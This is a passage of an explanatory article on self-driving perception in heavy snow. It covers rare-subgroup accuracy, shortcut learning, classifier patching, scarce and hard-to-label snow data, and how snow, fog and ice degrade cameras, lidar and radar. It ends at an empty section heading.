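# Self-driving perception in heavy snow and other underrepresented conditions, and how classifiers are patched for rare subgroups

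## What is a rare subpopulation, and why does average accuracy hide it?

The perception model of a self-driving car is the trained software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, their classes and their positions. Developers train these models on recorded driving, and the large driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes. A perception model can therefore be very accurate overall and still make frequent mistakes in heavy snow, or in any other condition that is rare in its training data. Researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses by editing the trained model, by retraining it on the rare cases, and by generating artificial snow when real examples were scarce. It is hard to tell whether a fix has worked, mainly because average accuracy, the most common measure of a model's quality, barely changes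 when the model gets better or worse in a rare condition.

### From sensors to steering

Several times a second, the sensors deliver a new frame of camera images, lidar points and radar echoes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a current robotaxi processes each frame. An encoder fuses the three kinds of data over time and outputs a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that hold detail the object list leaves out. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, runs alongside the encoder and handles rare and complicated scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate validation layer checks those trajectories. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same route from sensors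 to driving actions on a single slide.

Not every system keeps an explicit object list. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the traditional modular design, which separates perception, prediction and planning, with end-to-end designs, which map raw sensor data straight to driving actions. Waymo's system is between the two. It passes embeddings along but also keeps the objects, partly so that the validation layer has something to check. A purely end-to-end system still has to respond to the bus in front of it, but if it fails in snow, engineers will have a harder time finding where the fault occurred.

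Research on this problem often uses classifiers and detectors. A classifier assigns an image, or a region of one, to a class such as "school bus" without locating the object. A detector does both, returning a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Detectors are harder to score than classifiers, which give one right or wrong answer per image. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) count a detection as correct when its class matches the human label and the area its box shares with the labelled box is more than half the area the two cover together. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more of the real objects but also raises more false alarms, so detectors are usually scored by average precision. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) explains, for lidar detectors, that this score summarises the whole curve of precision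 (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found).

### Rare classes, rare conditions and the long tail

A subpopulation, or subgroup, is a part of the data that shares a condition, such as vehicles on snow-covered roads. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define subpopulations from the label (what the object is) and the attributes (whatever else varies from image to image, such as weather or background). Two classes and two kinds of weather make four groups. The training data are then a weighted mixture,

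P(training) = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₙPₙ

where each P stands for the images within one group and each α for that group's share. On the road the groups are the same but the shares differ. A car whose training data came mostly from Arizona and which drives through Minnesota in January meets far more snow than its α for snow would suggest. Such a change in the shares is a subpopulation shift. It is one case of distribution shift, the general term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives.

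A snowplow is a rare class, while a bus in snow is a common class in a rare condition. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) formalizes this distinction. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar scene, so its label has a probability near zero in the training data. In a co-variate corner case, the label is familiar, but the sensor data as a whole resemble almost nothing in the training set. The two cases need different remedies. A classifier with no "snowplow" class can't identify a snowplow in any weather, so someone has to add the class and label examples of it. When a classifier trained to recognize buses misses one in snow, it already has the correct class but fails to choose it.

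A condition is rare in this sense if it seldom appears in the dataset, however common it is in the world. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier taxonomy lists traffic jams as an anomaly, even though the BMW and Daimler systems that take over driving under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams. By the same logic, snow is no longer a corner case once the training data contain enough of it.

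"Snow" may also be too coarse a group. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them on snowy ones. Averaged over four classes, the detectors lost 16 to 24% of their clear-weather score, but cars lost practically nothing, pedestrians 1 to 11%, trucks 24 to 40% and buses 45 to 66%. The bus figure is uncertain because the snowy test images contain only 68 buses, against 2,371 cars. Those images also come from a different dataset than the training images, and the bus score fell about as far in rain, so snow itself may not be the main cause. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that in the dataset that supplied the snowy images, objects in clear scenes tend to be smaller and harder to detect than objects in bad weather, and some bad-weather portions even yielded higher scores. A gap between clear and snowy scores therefore reflects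 these other differences as well as the weather.

Heavy snow belongs to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but that drivers, taken together, meet regularly. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for long-tail situations. Automated rules flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. That figure doesn't estimate how often it snows, because their categories cover situations such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road, but not weather. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces another long-tail driving dataset that does include adverse weather. It also ranks situations by frequency in an older reference dataset and counts any outside the most common 80% as long-tail. Night driving qualifies under that rule, because 88% of the reference scenes are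 daytime. "Long tail" can therefore refer to anything from a few hundredths of a percent to about an eighth of all driving.

### Why a visible bus can go unrecognised

Falling snow blocks the view, but a model can also fail to recognize a clearly visible bus because the road beneath it is white. The likely cause is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the standard example of a cow on grass. If nearly every training photograph of a cow shows a pasture, detecting grass works almost as well as detecting cows, but it fails when the cow is on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, so it did well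 on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

For vehicles, the corresponding cue is the road surface. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) found that a standard image classifier relied on the road to recognise race cars.

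Newer models also depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that fitted them less and less well. All 35 models they tested lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-fitting backgrounds to the worst. These included CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Shown only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13% of the time. Most of the evidence does come from the object itself, since accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 points on a plain background. Natural scenes produced most of the interference. On some backgrounds, more often human-made ones, accuracy rose with the mismatch, which matters for streets. The general dependence on background is well established, but measuring its size for a bus on a snowy road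 requires images of buses and snowy roads.

### What the average leaves out

Average accuracy is the accuracy of each group multiplied by that group's share of the data, added up. Suppose that 99% of test images are clear and a classifier gets 95% of them right, while 1% are snowy and it gets 60% of those right. The average is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 60 = 94.65%. Now a developer repairs the model, and its accuracy on snow rises to 90%. In a test set of 10,000 images, the change looks like this:

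| Images | Number | Accuracy before | Errors before | Accuracy after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 95% | 495 | 95% | 495 |
| Snowy | 100 | 60% | 40 | 90% | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 94.65% | 535 | 94.95% | 505 |

The repair removes three quarters of the errors in snow but raises average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Scores on two fresh test sets of this size would often differ that much by chance. If the repair had also lowered accuracy on clear images by 0.3 points, the average would have stayed the same, and a developer watching only the average would have concluded that nothing had changed. But snow is concentrated in certain trips. For a passenger in a snowstorm, nearly all the images are snowy, so the accuracy that matters is 60% before the repair and 90% after it, unless heavy snow is outside the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which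 the system is designed to work.

The share in this example is invented but not extreme. Santurkar and colleagues found snow in 246 of the 50,000 test images (about half a percent) in ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing image classifiers.

Real classifiers have accuracy gaps as wide as the one in the invented example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds so that waterbirds nearly always appeared over water; only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard classifier was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group. For classifying hair colour in celebrity portraits, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Blond men make up 1% of those portraits, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). Training accuracy didn't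 reveal either gap, because the same classifiers got at least 99.9% of the training images right even in the worst group.

Newer models still have trouble with the bird images. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, ran two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, on them without further training, and let each model answer only when its confidence passed a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the models answered about 80% of images, they answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often on the least-answered combination of bird and background than on the images overall. A different confidence score cut that gap to between 4 and 6 points but led to somewhat more errors overall.

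An alternative is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In the snow example, it rises from 60% to 90%, which makes the repair easy to see. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it next to the average for this reason. Developers must define the groups beforehand, however, and those who group by weather alone may never notice the errors on buses. Rare groups are also small, so their measured accuracy is imprecise. For example, 60 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision in the worst class, which in a car means braking for buses that are not there.

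### What a patch has to do

A patch is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to fix one subgroup without changing other behaviour. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) uses the word for raising accuracy on new tasks without lowering it elsewhere, but notes that it can still fall elsewhere, especially in smaller models. The narrower term is model editing, which *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) describes as changing a network's behaviour on a stated target while leaving the rest intact.

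Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, set three demands, much as *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) had done before them:

- Reliability: the patched model gives the right answer on the cases used to make the patch.
- Generalization: it also gives the right answer on neighbouring cases that played no part in the patch, such as other images from the same subpopulation.
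- Locality: on everything else, its answers are the same as before.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a school bus in snow "snowplow". A patch that only memorises that photograph won't help with the next bus. If the patch instead makes the model answer "school bus" whenever a picture contains snow, it will correct every snowy bus but mislabel the snowplows. Locality, the requirement that a patch leave the model's other predictions unchanged, preserves old mistakes as well as correct answers if applied strictly. Developers of driving software have most reason to fear regressions, which are cases the model got right before the patch and gets wrong after it.

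Generalization and locality conflict because no one can say exactly which cases are similar enough to the corrected one that they should change too. For example, it is unclear whether a patch for buses in snow should change anything for a pedestrian in snow. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that results still vary widely. Every method it compared could correct a single recognition error, but IKE carried the correction over to related cases almost perfectly and badly disturbed unrelated ones, while GRACE left unrelated cases almost untouched and carried over very little to related ones.

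Santurkar and colleagues at MIT used heavy snow as a test case for patching a classifier. They wanted a subpopulation that was underrepresented in the training data and chose vehicles in heavy snow, a setting they said "could be pertinent to self-driving cars". Their method changes the weights of one layer so that the model treats snowy road as it treats ordinary road. The model was an ImageNet classifier rather than part of a driving system, so it didn't use lidar or video, or draw boxes around objects. For test images, they searched Flickr for seven road-related classes "on snow", including school buses, fire trucks and motor scooters, and picked out by hand the pictures that showed a snowy road. They found around 20 photographs per class, but only nine for traffic lights.

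## Why is heavy snow scarce in training data?

Waymo films its own driving but has much the same shortage that the MIT researchers found on Flickr. Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, told The Verge in October 2025 that snowy conditions are often less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent (Hawkins, 2025, *Is Waymo ready for winter?*). Two days later, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reported "tens of thousands of miles" in snow and over 100 million fully autonomous miles.

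Dividing one mileage by the other puts snow at between 0.01% and 0.1% of miles, far below 5%. Both statements can still be true, because Chen gave a ceiling and a dataset doesn't have to mirror the miles a fleet drives. Engineers can keep every snowy recording and discard most of the routine ones. The mileages may also count different things, since some of the snowy miles probably had a human at the wheel. Both statements are a year old, so they leave out the winter of 2025–26, when Waymo drove in several snowy cities.

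### Where and when the cars drive

Waymo started in places with little or no snow. Hawkins lists Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Austin, and calls the preference for warm, dry climates strategic. The rest of the field did much the same. Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Boreas* that development had so far aimed at reliability in ideal conditions, such as the sunny climates of San Francisco and Phoenix, and that rain and snow were still outside the operating limits of many systems. A fleet that carries passengers in Phoenix every day adds clear-weather data every day, so the share of data from snowy driving shrinks unless snowy driving grows as fast as the service.

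Snow data therefore came from special trips. According to Fortune (2017), Waymo took its minivans to Tahoe, in the mountains of California and Nevada, in March 2017 to collect snow data for training, and had run similar tests there in 2012. It has since driven regularly in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. Each trip captures only the kinds of snow that happen to fall. In a post about its Michigan tests, Waymo (2017) distinguished light fall, dense flakes, powdery dust and slanted sleet, which leave anything from solid snowbanks to a thin layer of ice on the road. If snow makes up a few percent of the data, blizzards on unploughed streets make up only a small part of that.

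Even a cold city gets snow for only part of the year, and in some years it gets hardly any. Waymo began testing in Denver in September 2025, partly for the winter weather, and the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. Metzger reports in *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* that a dozen cars spent five months mapping the city and met almost no snow. Waymo replied that whatever one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, and mentioned snowstorms in Minneapolis and lake-effect snow elsewhere in the Midwest. That is a fair answer for the perception model, because a bus in snow looks similar in Denver and Minneapolis, but a weaker one for whatever is particular to Denver, such as how the city ploughs its streets.

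A very large dataset can also miss much of winter because of when it was collected. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses footage that the company NATIX collected between June and December 2025, so January, February and March are missing even though the footage covers 28 countries across Europe, North America and Japan. Waymo fills its own off-season with simulation, according to its *What’s in the forecast*.

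Bad weather also keeps cars off the road, and a parked fleet records no driving. Waymo may pause its service when a storm makes the roads unsafe, as it did in the Bay Area before the storms of Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). Pauses are rare, so the fleet loses few miles overall, but it loses the ones in the worst weather. A dataset that such a fleet gathers will contain light snow and very little heavy snow, even in a city with plenty of both. A company can still send out test cars with trained drivers, though that means another special trip.

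### The snow that gets filtered out

Some of the snow footage that cars record is discarded before training. The ZYT AI Team's *ZYT-World* (2026) describes how the team prepared recordings from a production fleet to train a world model, a network that generates driving video for simulation. Dry weather dominated the raw recordings, so the team thinned out the common conditions and kept the rare ones. After rebalancing, dry weather still made up 93.7% of the clips, and rain, fog and snow together about 6.3%. A final filter then removed around 2% of clips because a dirty lens or heavy precipitation had badly degraded them.

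*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes similar filters, which discard clips that are severely blurred or much too dark or too bright. Footage of a whiteout could fail both the blur and brightness filters. These filters make sense for a video generator, which would otherwise learn to generate blurry video, but a perception model needs some of those clips because they show conditions the car will face. Developers who reuse one filtered dataset for both purposes would lose heavy snow footage unintentionally.

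### Labelling what nobody can see

A recording is of little use for training a classifier or detector until someone has labelled it, and snow makes this slow. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow, and professional annotators assigned a class to every pixel. Parts of such images are unreadable even to a person, so the annotators worked in two stages. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty from the image alone, then used the original video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place to fill in or correct the rest. To get the clear photographs, the researchers had to drive every route a second time and match the two drives by GPS.

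Each image took 3.3 hours to label on average. If the thousand snowy images took about as long as the others, they required 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's full-time work. Skipping the second stage of labelling saves time but makes the labels less accurate. BDD100K, a large American dataset, used the same labelling procedure in bad weather as in good, and Sakaridis and colleagues, who were presenting a rival dataset, call the resulting labels unreliable. Their criticism seems plausible, since it is hard to see how an annotator could correctly outline a kerb under snow from a single image.

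Falling snow causes a different problem for lidar, because the flakes reflect the laser and appear as points in the scan. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) has labelled boxes around vehicles and pedestrians but no labels for the snow points, which limits its use for research on removing those points, as *LIORNet* (2026) notes. The Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS) labels every point, with separate classes for falling and accumulated snow, but it contains 1,828 scans, compared with 32,754 in CADC, according to *LiSnowNet* (2022). Boreas, which Burnett and colleagues recorded in Toronto over a full year, includes drives in falling snow, but all 7,111 of its labelled lidar frames come from sunny weather.

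For some tasks, the correct output cannot be recorded. A model that removes snow from video should learn from the same moment filmed with and without snow, and no camera can film both. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) works around this by overlaying snow filmed in front of a black screen on separate background recordings.

Automatic labelling is cheaper. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses large pretrained models to label a small set of fog, rain and snow images, and *ZYT-World* takes its object boxes directly from the cars' perception software. The ZYT team accepts that these boxes include misses and false alarms. This is a serious weakness in snow, because if the perception model overlooks a bus, the labels will omit it too, and a model trained on those labels will be trained as if the bus weren't there.

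### How much snow the public datasets contain

Most academic work on driving perception uses a handful of public datasets. Burnett and colleagues found no snow in KITTI, nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset, as Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues had two years earlier in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020). Cityscapes has no images from intense weather, according to *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024). The BDD100K figure is a count by Sakaridis and colleagues, and the locations of the Waymo Open drives come from *CROWD* (2026), a survey and dataset of dashcam driving.

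| Dataset | Place | Size | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 15,000 labelled frames | None |
| Cityscapes | Mostly German cities | Thousands of labelled images | No intense weather |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 40,000 labelled frames | None |
| Waymo Open (perception) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 230,000 labelled frames | None |
| BDD100K | United States, including New York and the Bay Area | 100,000 videos; 10,000 images labelled by pixel | 765 of the 10,000 images (7.7%) |
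| CADC | Waterloo, Ontario | 7,000 labelled frames from 75 drives | Snow-covered road in 57 drives (76%) |
| Boreas | Toronto | 350 km in 44 drives | Several drives, but no labelled frames |
| WADS | Upper Michigan | 1,828 labelled lidar scans | Essentially all |
| ACDC | Switzerland | 4,006 labelled images | 1,000 images (25%) |
| WOD-E2E (2025) | Anonymised cities | 4,021 segments, about 12 hours | Some |
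| PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles (NVIDIA) | 25 countries | 1,727 hours | Varied weather |

BDD100K is the exception among the general-purpose datasets. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) set out to make it diverse in geography and weather, and its 7.7% share of snow images is higher than Chen's figure for Waymo. That is still only 765 images, and their labels are of doubtful quality.

The specialised winter datasets have high shares of snow but are small. Pitropov and colleagues recorded CADC on just three days, over 20 km of road, so its 7,000 frames repeatedly show the same few streets. Unusually, they also measured how hard it was snowing, by running a filter that removes snow from lidar data and counting the points it removed in a box around the car. They called 25 to 249 points light snow, 500 to 749 heavy and 750 or more extreme.

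Few others define snow so carefully. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, marks each dataset with a tick or a cross for snow, so a dataset with one snowy drive gets the same mark as one that covers a whole winter. Researchers also disagree about which datasets include snow. Pitropov and colleagues say the Oxford RobotCar dataset has one snowy drive, but Burnett and colleagues give it a cross because the snow was on the ground and none was falling. Snow on the ground is what matters for a classifier that relies on the road surface.

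A developer can't simply combine the winter datasets with a clear-weather one, either. *Beyond the Snowflakes* compares KITTI with CADC and a newly labelled version of WADS. The three datasets used different lidars, and cars are farther away on average in both snowy sets than in KITTI. Car sizes also differ, with the longest cars in CADC and the shortest in WADS. A model trained on the mixture could learn to associate snow with distant cars or with a particular sensor.

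Newer datasets are much larger but have not clearly closed the gap. NVIDIA's covers more than 2,500 cities, so it almost certainly contains more snow than any of the older sets, but finding that snow takes work. *DriveWAM* (2026) ran a vision-language model over all 306,152 clips in its copy of the NVIDIA dataset to tag each one as clear, rainy, snowy or foggy. Waymo's long-tail set, WOD-E2E (Xu et al.), has no weather category to search by. The paper includes a snowy scene among its examples, but the city names are hidden, so outsiders can't use geography to estimate how many more there are.

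*PAVE* (2025) has over 140 hours of data from production cars but only two weather labels, clear and rain. In *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), Lisus, Papais and colleagues extended the Boreas dataset to nine routes and 643 km, and repeated some of the routes in different weather. *SnowyLane* (2025) found no suitable lane-detection data for snow-covered roads and introduced a synthetic dataset of 60,000 winter frames and 20,000 summer frames.

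### How conditions multiply

Snow is only one of the things that can make a scene rare. Suppose that snow appears in 2% of frames, that 30% of frames are from night driving, and that a school bus appears in 0.1%. The night figure is realistic, since 27.5% of Xiaomi's driving samples and about a third of the ZYT clips are from night driving. If the three were independent, the share of frames with all of them would be

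0.02 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.000006,

or 6 frames per million. A camera that saves ten frames a second needs about 28 hours to record a million. NVIDIA's 1,727 hours would come to some 62 million frames at that rate, of which about 370 would show a school bus on a snowy night. But frames come in runs. If each bus stays in view for five seconds, it accounts for 50 of them, and the 370 frames show seven or eight buses.

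CADC has the same problem on a small scale. It contains 983 labels for full-sized school buses, but each drive has at most 100 labelled frames, so those labels could come from as few as ten buses.

The real share could be well above or below 6 per million, because the conditions are not independent. The correct formula is

P(snow, night, bus) = P(snow) × P(night, given snow) × P(bus, given snow and night).

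Winter nights are long, so perhaps half of all snowy frames are dark. School buses may be more common in these frames than in average ones, because the morning run in a northern December may start before sunrise. If buses appeared in 0.2% of dark, snowy frames, the total would be 20 per million frames. But buses run only on term-time mornings and afternoons, and schools close in the heaviest snow, so the rate could be lower. At 0.02%, the total would be 2 per million. Snowplows are clearly more common in snow. CADC has 1,497 snowplow labels, about 1.5 times as many as for full-sized school buses, a ratio that would be very unusual on an ordinary road in June.

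How people collect the data also affects which conditions appear together. Sakaridis and colleagues allowed only one adverse condition in each ACDC recording to keep the conditions separate. A quarter of the dataset's images show snow and a quarter show night. If the two were independent, about 250 images would show both, but none do.

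## What do snow, fog and glare do to sensors and to the models that read them?

More snow footage would fix only some of the mistakes that a perception model makes in snow. If ice covers the camera, the image contains no trace of the bus ahead, so training can't teach the model to find it there. But if the bus is in plain view on a white street and the model labels it a snowplow, the image contains enough information to identify the bus. A patch can help in this case because the model has rarely seen a bus in snow.

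Statisticians similarly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and remains however much a model learns, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Snow seems to cause both. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Hard is Snow?* that measuring its effect takes labelled recordings of clear and snowy weather, ideally from the same driving environment. For their dataset, they recorded 74 pairs of sequences in the same season, on similar roads and with the same vehicle. In preliminary tests of object detectors, they found that snow acted both as noise and as a distinct kind of data.

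A definition based on training data alone, like that of Schmidt and colleagues, can obscure this distinction. They put overexposed images in the same category as bad weather, but training on more overexposed images won't show a model what was behind the glare. They do treat separately situations in which the current frame lacks necessary information and the system has to infer it from earlier frames or prior knowledge. Another sensor may also still pick up a signal that the first has lost. A rough way to check whether a camera image still contains enough information is to see whether a person can find the object in it.

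### What each sensor loses

Fog and fine snow reduce the contrast in a camera's image. The particles scatter some of an object's light out of its path and scatter other light into it, so distant objects fade into the background. Over a distance d, the share of contrast that remains is about e^(−αd), where α, the attenuation coefficient, measures how thick the fog or snow is. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested detectors in simulated fog with coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At 0.02, a car 50 m away keeps 37% of its contrast and a car 100 m away keeps 14%. A model can still use a faint outline, and image processing can strengthen it, unless the outline is weaker than the camera's noise.

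Glare destroys information more abruptly. Each pixel has a maximum value, and when low sun or its reflection off snow pushes part of the image past that maximum, every shade there becomes the same white. Darkening the picture afterwards only turns that area a uniform grey. A shorter exposure would have kept the detail, but the camera has to set the exposure before taking the picture.

A covered lens is common in bad weather. K-Radar is a dataset of 35,000 frames that deliberately covers seven kinds of weather. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) estimate in *DinoRADE* that rain, fog, sleet or snow partially blocked the camera's view in 7,500 of those frames, heavily blocked it in 4,800 and fully blocked it in 4,900, or one frame in seven. These blocked frames make up about half the dataset. Ordinary driving would produce a far smaller share because it includes less bad weather.

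For lidar, Northrop, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Can Automated Vehicles "See" in Minnesota?*, give the power that returns from a distance R as a product of four terms. If the air is equally thick all the way, it comes to

P(R) = K · G(R) · β(R) · e^(−2αR)

where K describes the instrument, G(R) the geometry, β(R) how strongly whatever is at that distance scatters light back, and the last term what the air removes. The exponent has a 2 in it because the light travels out and back.

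Suppose that a lidar can detect a dark car at most 200 m away in clear air, and that α then rises to 0.01 per metre. For a car wider than the beam, G falls with the square of the distance, so the new limit is the R at which e^(−0.02R)/R² equals 1/200², or about 85 m. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in under three seconds. Beyond 85 m, the echo is too weak for the detector to pick out, so no perception model can use it.

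Within that range, a weak echo can still give an accurate distance, because lidar calculates distance from the echo's timing, not its strength. Northrop and colleagues put a lidar in a fog chamber with a target about 5 m away. When the fog had cut visibility to 3.3 m, the lidar's distance reading was off by only 2 cm.

The equation suits fog better than snow. Fog droplets are small and evenly spread, and in the chamber the lidar's signal closely followed the readings of a separate visibility sensor. When the same researchers aimed an indoor lidar at a vehicle outside during a snowstorm in March 2021, the strength of the vehicle's echo did not follow the visibility readings. Snowflakes are larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so one pulse may miss them all while the next hits a flake close to the sensor and returns early, leaving a faint point in mid-air. According to *Beyond the Snowflakes*,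 such points made up 9% of the average scan in its version of the WADS dataset and 28% of the worst scan.

Software can delete many of these false points. The Minnesota team's filter removes points that are close to the sensor, faint and above the ground. But a flake that reflects a pulse also blocks it from reaching the bus behind the flake, and a filter can't restore that missing point.

Radar gets through snow and fog better because small particles disturb its longer waves much less. Car radars typically operate at around 77 GHz, where a wave is about 4 mm long, some 2,500 times the wavelength of the Minnesota lidar. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. However, Leitgeb and colleagues explain that its low angular resolution makes it hard to separate small objects. A radar with a resolution of one degree cannot separate objects less than about 0.9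 m apart at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes radar's picture as coarse geometry. Radar lacks detail in every kind of weather, which is why few developers would rely on it to tell a bus from a snowplow.

Ice on the housing can disable any of these sensors. Northrop and colleagues drove with a lidar on the roof in moderate snow and again in a snowstorm. Flakes quickly formed a layer of ice on the lens, and someone had to clean it by hand every three minutes, which was impossible on the highway. In a severe storm, the ice could block 99% of the data, and at worst the lidar did not detect a single vehicle on the highway, even though its maker rated it for rain, snow and fog. Radar is also vulnerable, and Fortune (2016) reported that Volvo had moved its radar behind the windshield to keep snow and ice off it. Waymo has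 since added small wipers for its rooftop lidar and stronger heaters for all its sensors, according to Hawkins. Such hardware helps with a blocked lens more than any patch to the model does.

Ice can also coat the objects around a sensor and change the signal they return. In TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar* (2026), engineers cooled a chamber to −15°C and froze eight layers of water onto a road sign, plants, a glass panel and a metal reflector. The lidar echoes from the sign, plants and glass grew weaker, while those from the reflector grew stronger. The plants and glass also returned fewer points, but the sign returned as many as before, so it should remain detectable.

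### When the bus is in plain view

A classifier can mislabel a bus in snow as a snowplow because it has learned a shortcut, which Kim and Do (2025) write as "vehicle + snow → snowplow" in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*. They attribute the shortcut to the scarcity of vehicles in snowy training scenes. They cite earlier work for the effect and do not measure how often it occurs.

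An example with invented numbers shows how the shortcut can override a visible bus. Suppose snow appears in 1% of the school bus photographs and 80% of the snowplow photographs in the training set. A classifier that treats the background as separate evidence will then count snow as favouring "snowplow" by 80 to 1. Now suppose a van hides half of a bus, and the visible half looks 20 times more like a bus than like a snowplow. On a snowy road, the combined evidence favours "snowplow" by 4 to 1. On a clear road, it would favour "bus" by about 99 to 1. The vehicle provides the same evidence in both images, so a patch that reduced the weight given to snow would correct the error.

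The example also suggests why such errors may depend on distance and obstruction. A large, unobstructed bus provides enough evidence to outweigh the background. Snow weakens the evidence for a vehicle by blurring or covering it, and strengthens the misleading evidence from the background by whitening the road.

Many real cases combine lost and unfamiliar signals. Phil Koopman, an expert in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Hawkins the example of a stop sign with only a third showing through the snow. That third is enough for people to recognise the sign, but a model may not recognise it if its training data contained no partly covered stop signs. Training on such signs should help, but not when snow covers the sign completely.

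Lane markings are a harder case. On a dry road, the Minnesota lidar could pick out the lanes because paint and pavement reflect its light differently, but a layer of snow or meltwater hid them. A camera can't see paint under snow either, so patching a model that looks for painted lines won't help it find them. Human drivers steer by what is still visible, such as wheel tracks, snowbanks and the positions of other cars, and a model could learn to do the same. A car with a detailed map can also use lidar to recognise its surroundings and work out from the map where the lanes must be, as MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) describes. That works with snow on the ground, but less well while snow is falling.

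Snow can also make a model report objects that don't exist. *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026), which announces a dataset of real snowy driving in Finland, lists numerous "ghost objects" among the problems, along with disrupted lidar and vanished road markings. A ghost object may cause the car to brake unnecessarily on a slippery road.

### How far camera accuracy falls

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, including artificial snow, fog, blur and noise, to three standard test sets at five levels of severity. Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, kept 60% of its original score on PASCAL VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs, about 50% on the more varied COCO, and only 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. In some of the snowy images, it missed objects that a person could still see clearly, which suggests that it failed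 because the images were unfamiliar.

The size of the change to an image did not predict how much accuracy the detector lost. Fog alters almost every pixel but leaves local patterns such as edges mostly in place. Impulse noise replaces a few scattered pixels, which a person can easily ignore, yet it drastically reduced the detector's accuracy.

Real weather reduced accuracy less. The researchers trained the same kind of detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K. On real images, its average precision was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, a loss of 15% for snow. In a separate comparison, a detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, a loss of 28%. However, the weather in BDD100K is often mild, and many images labeled "rainy" show only a wet road.

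The newer detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested in 2026 did no better, with losses of 16 to 24%. The two experiments used different datasets and classes, so their results don't establish whether detectors have become more or less robust, but a loss of about a fifth is still common when a camera model trains only on clear scenes.

### Why lidar results disagree

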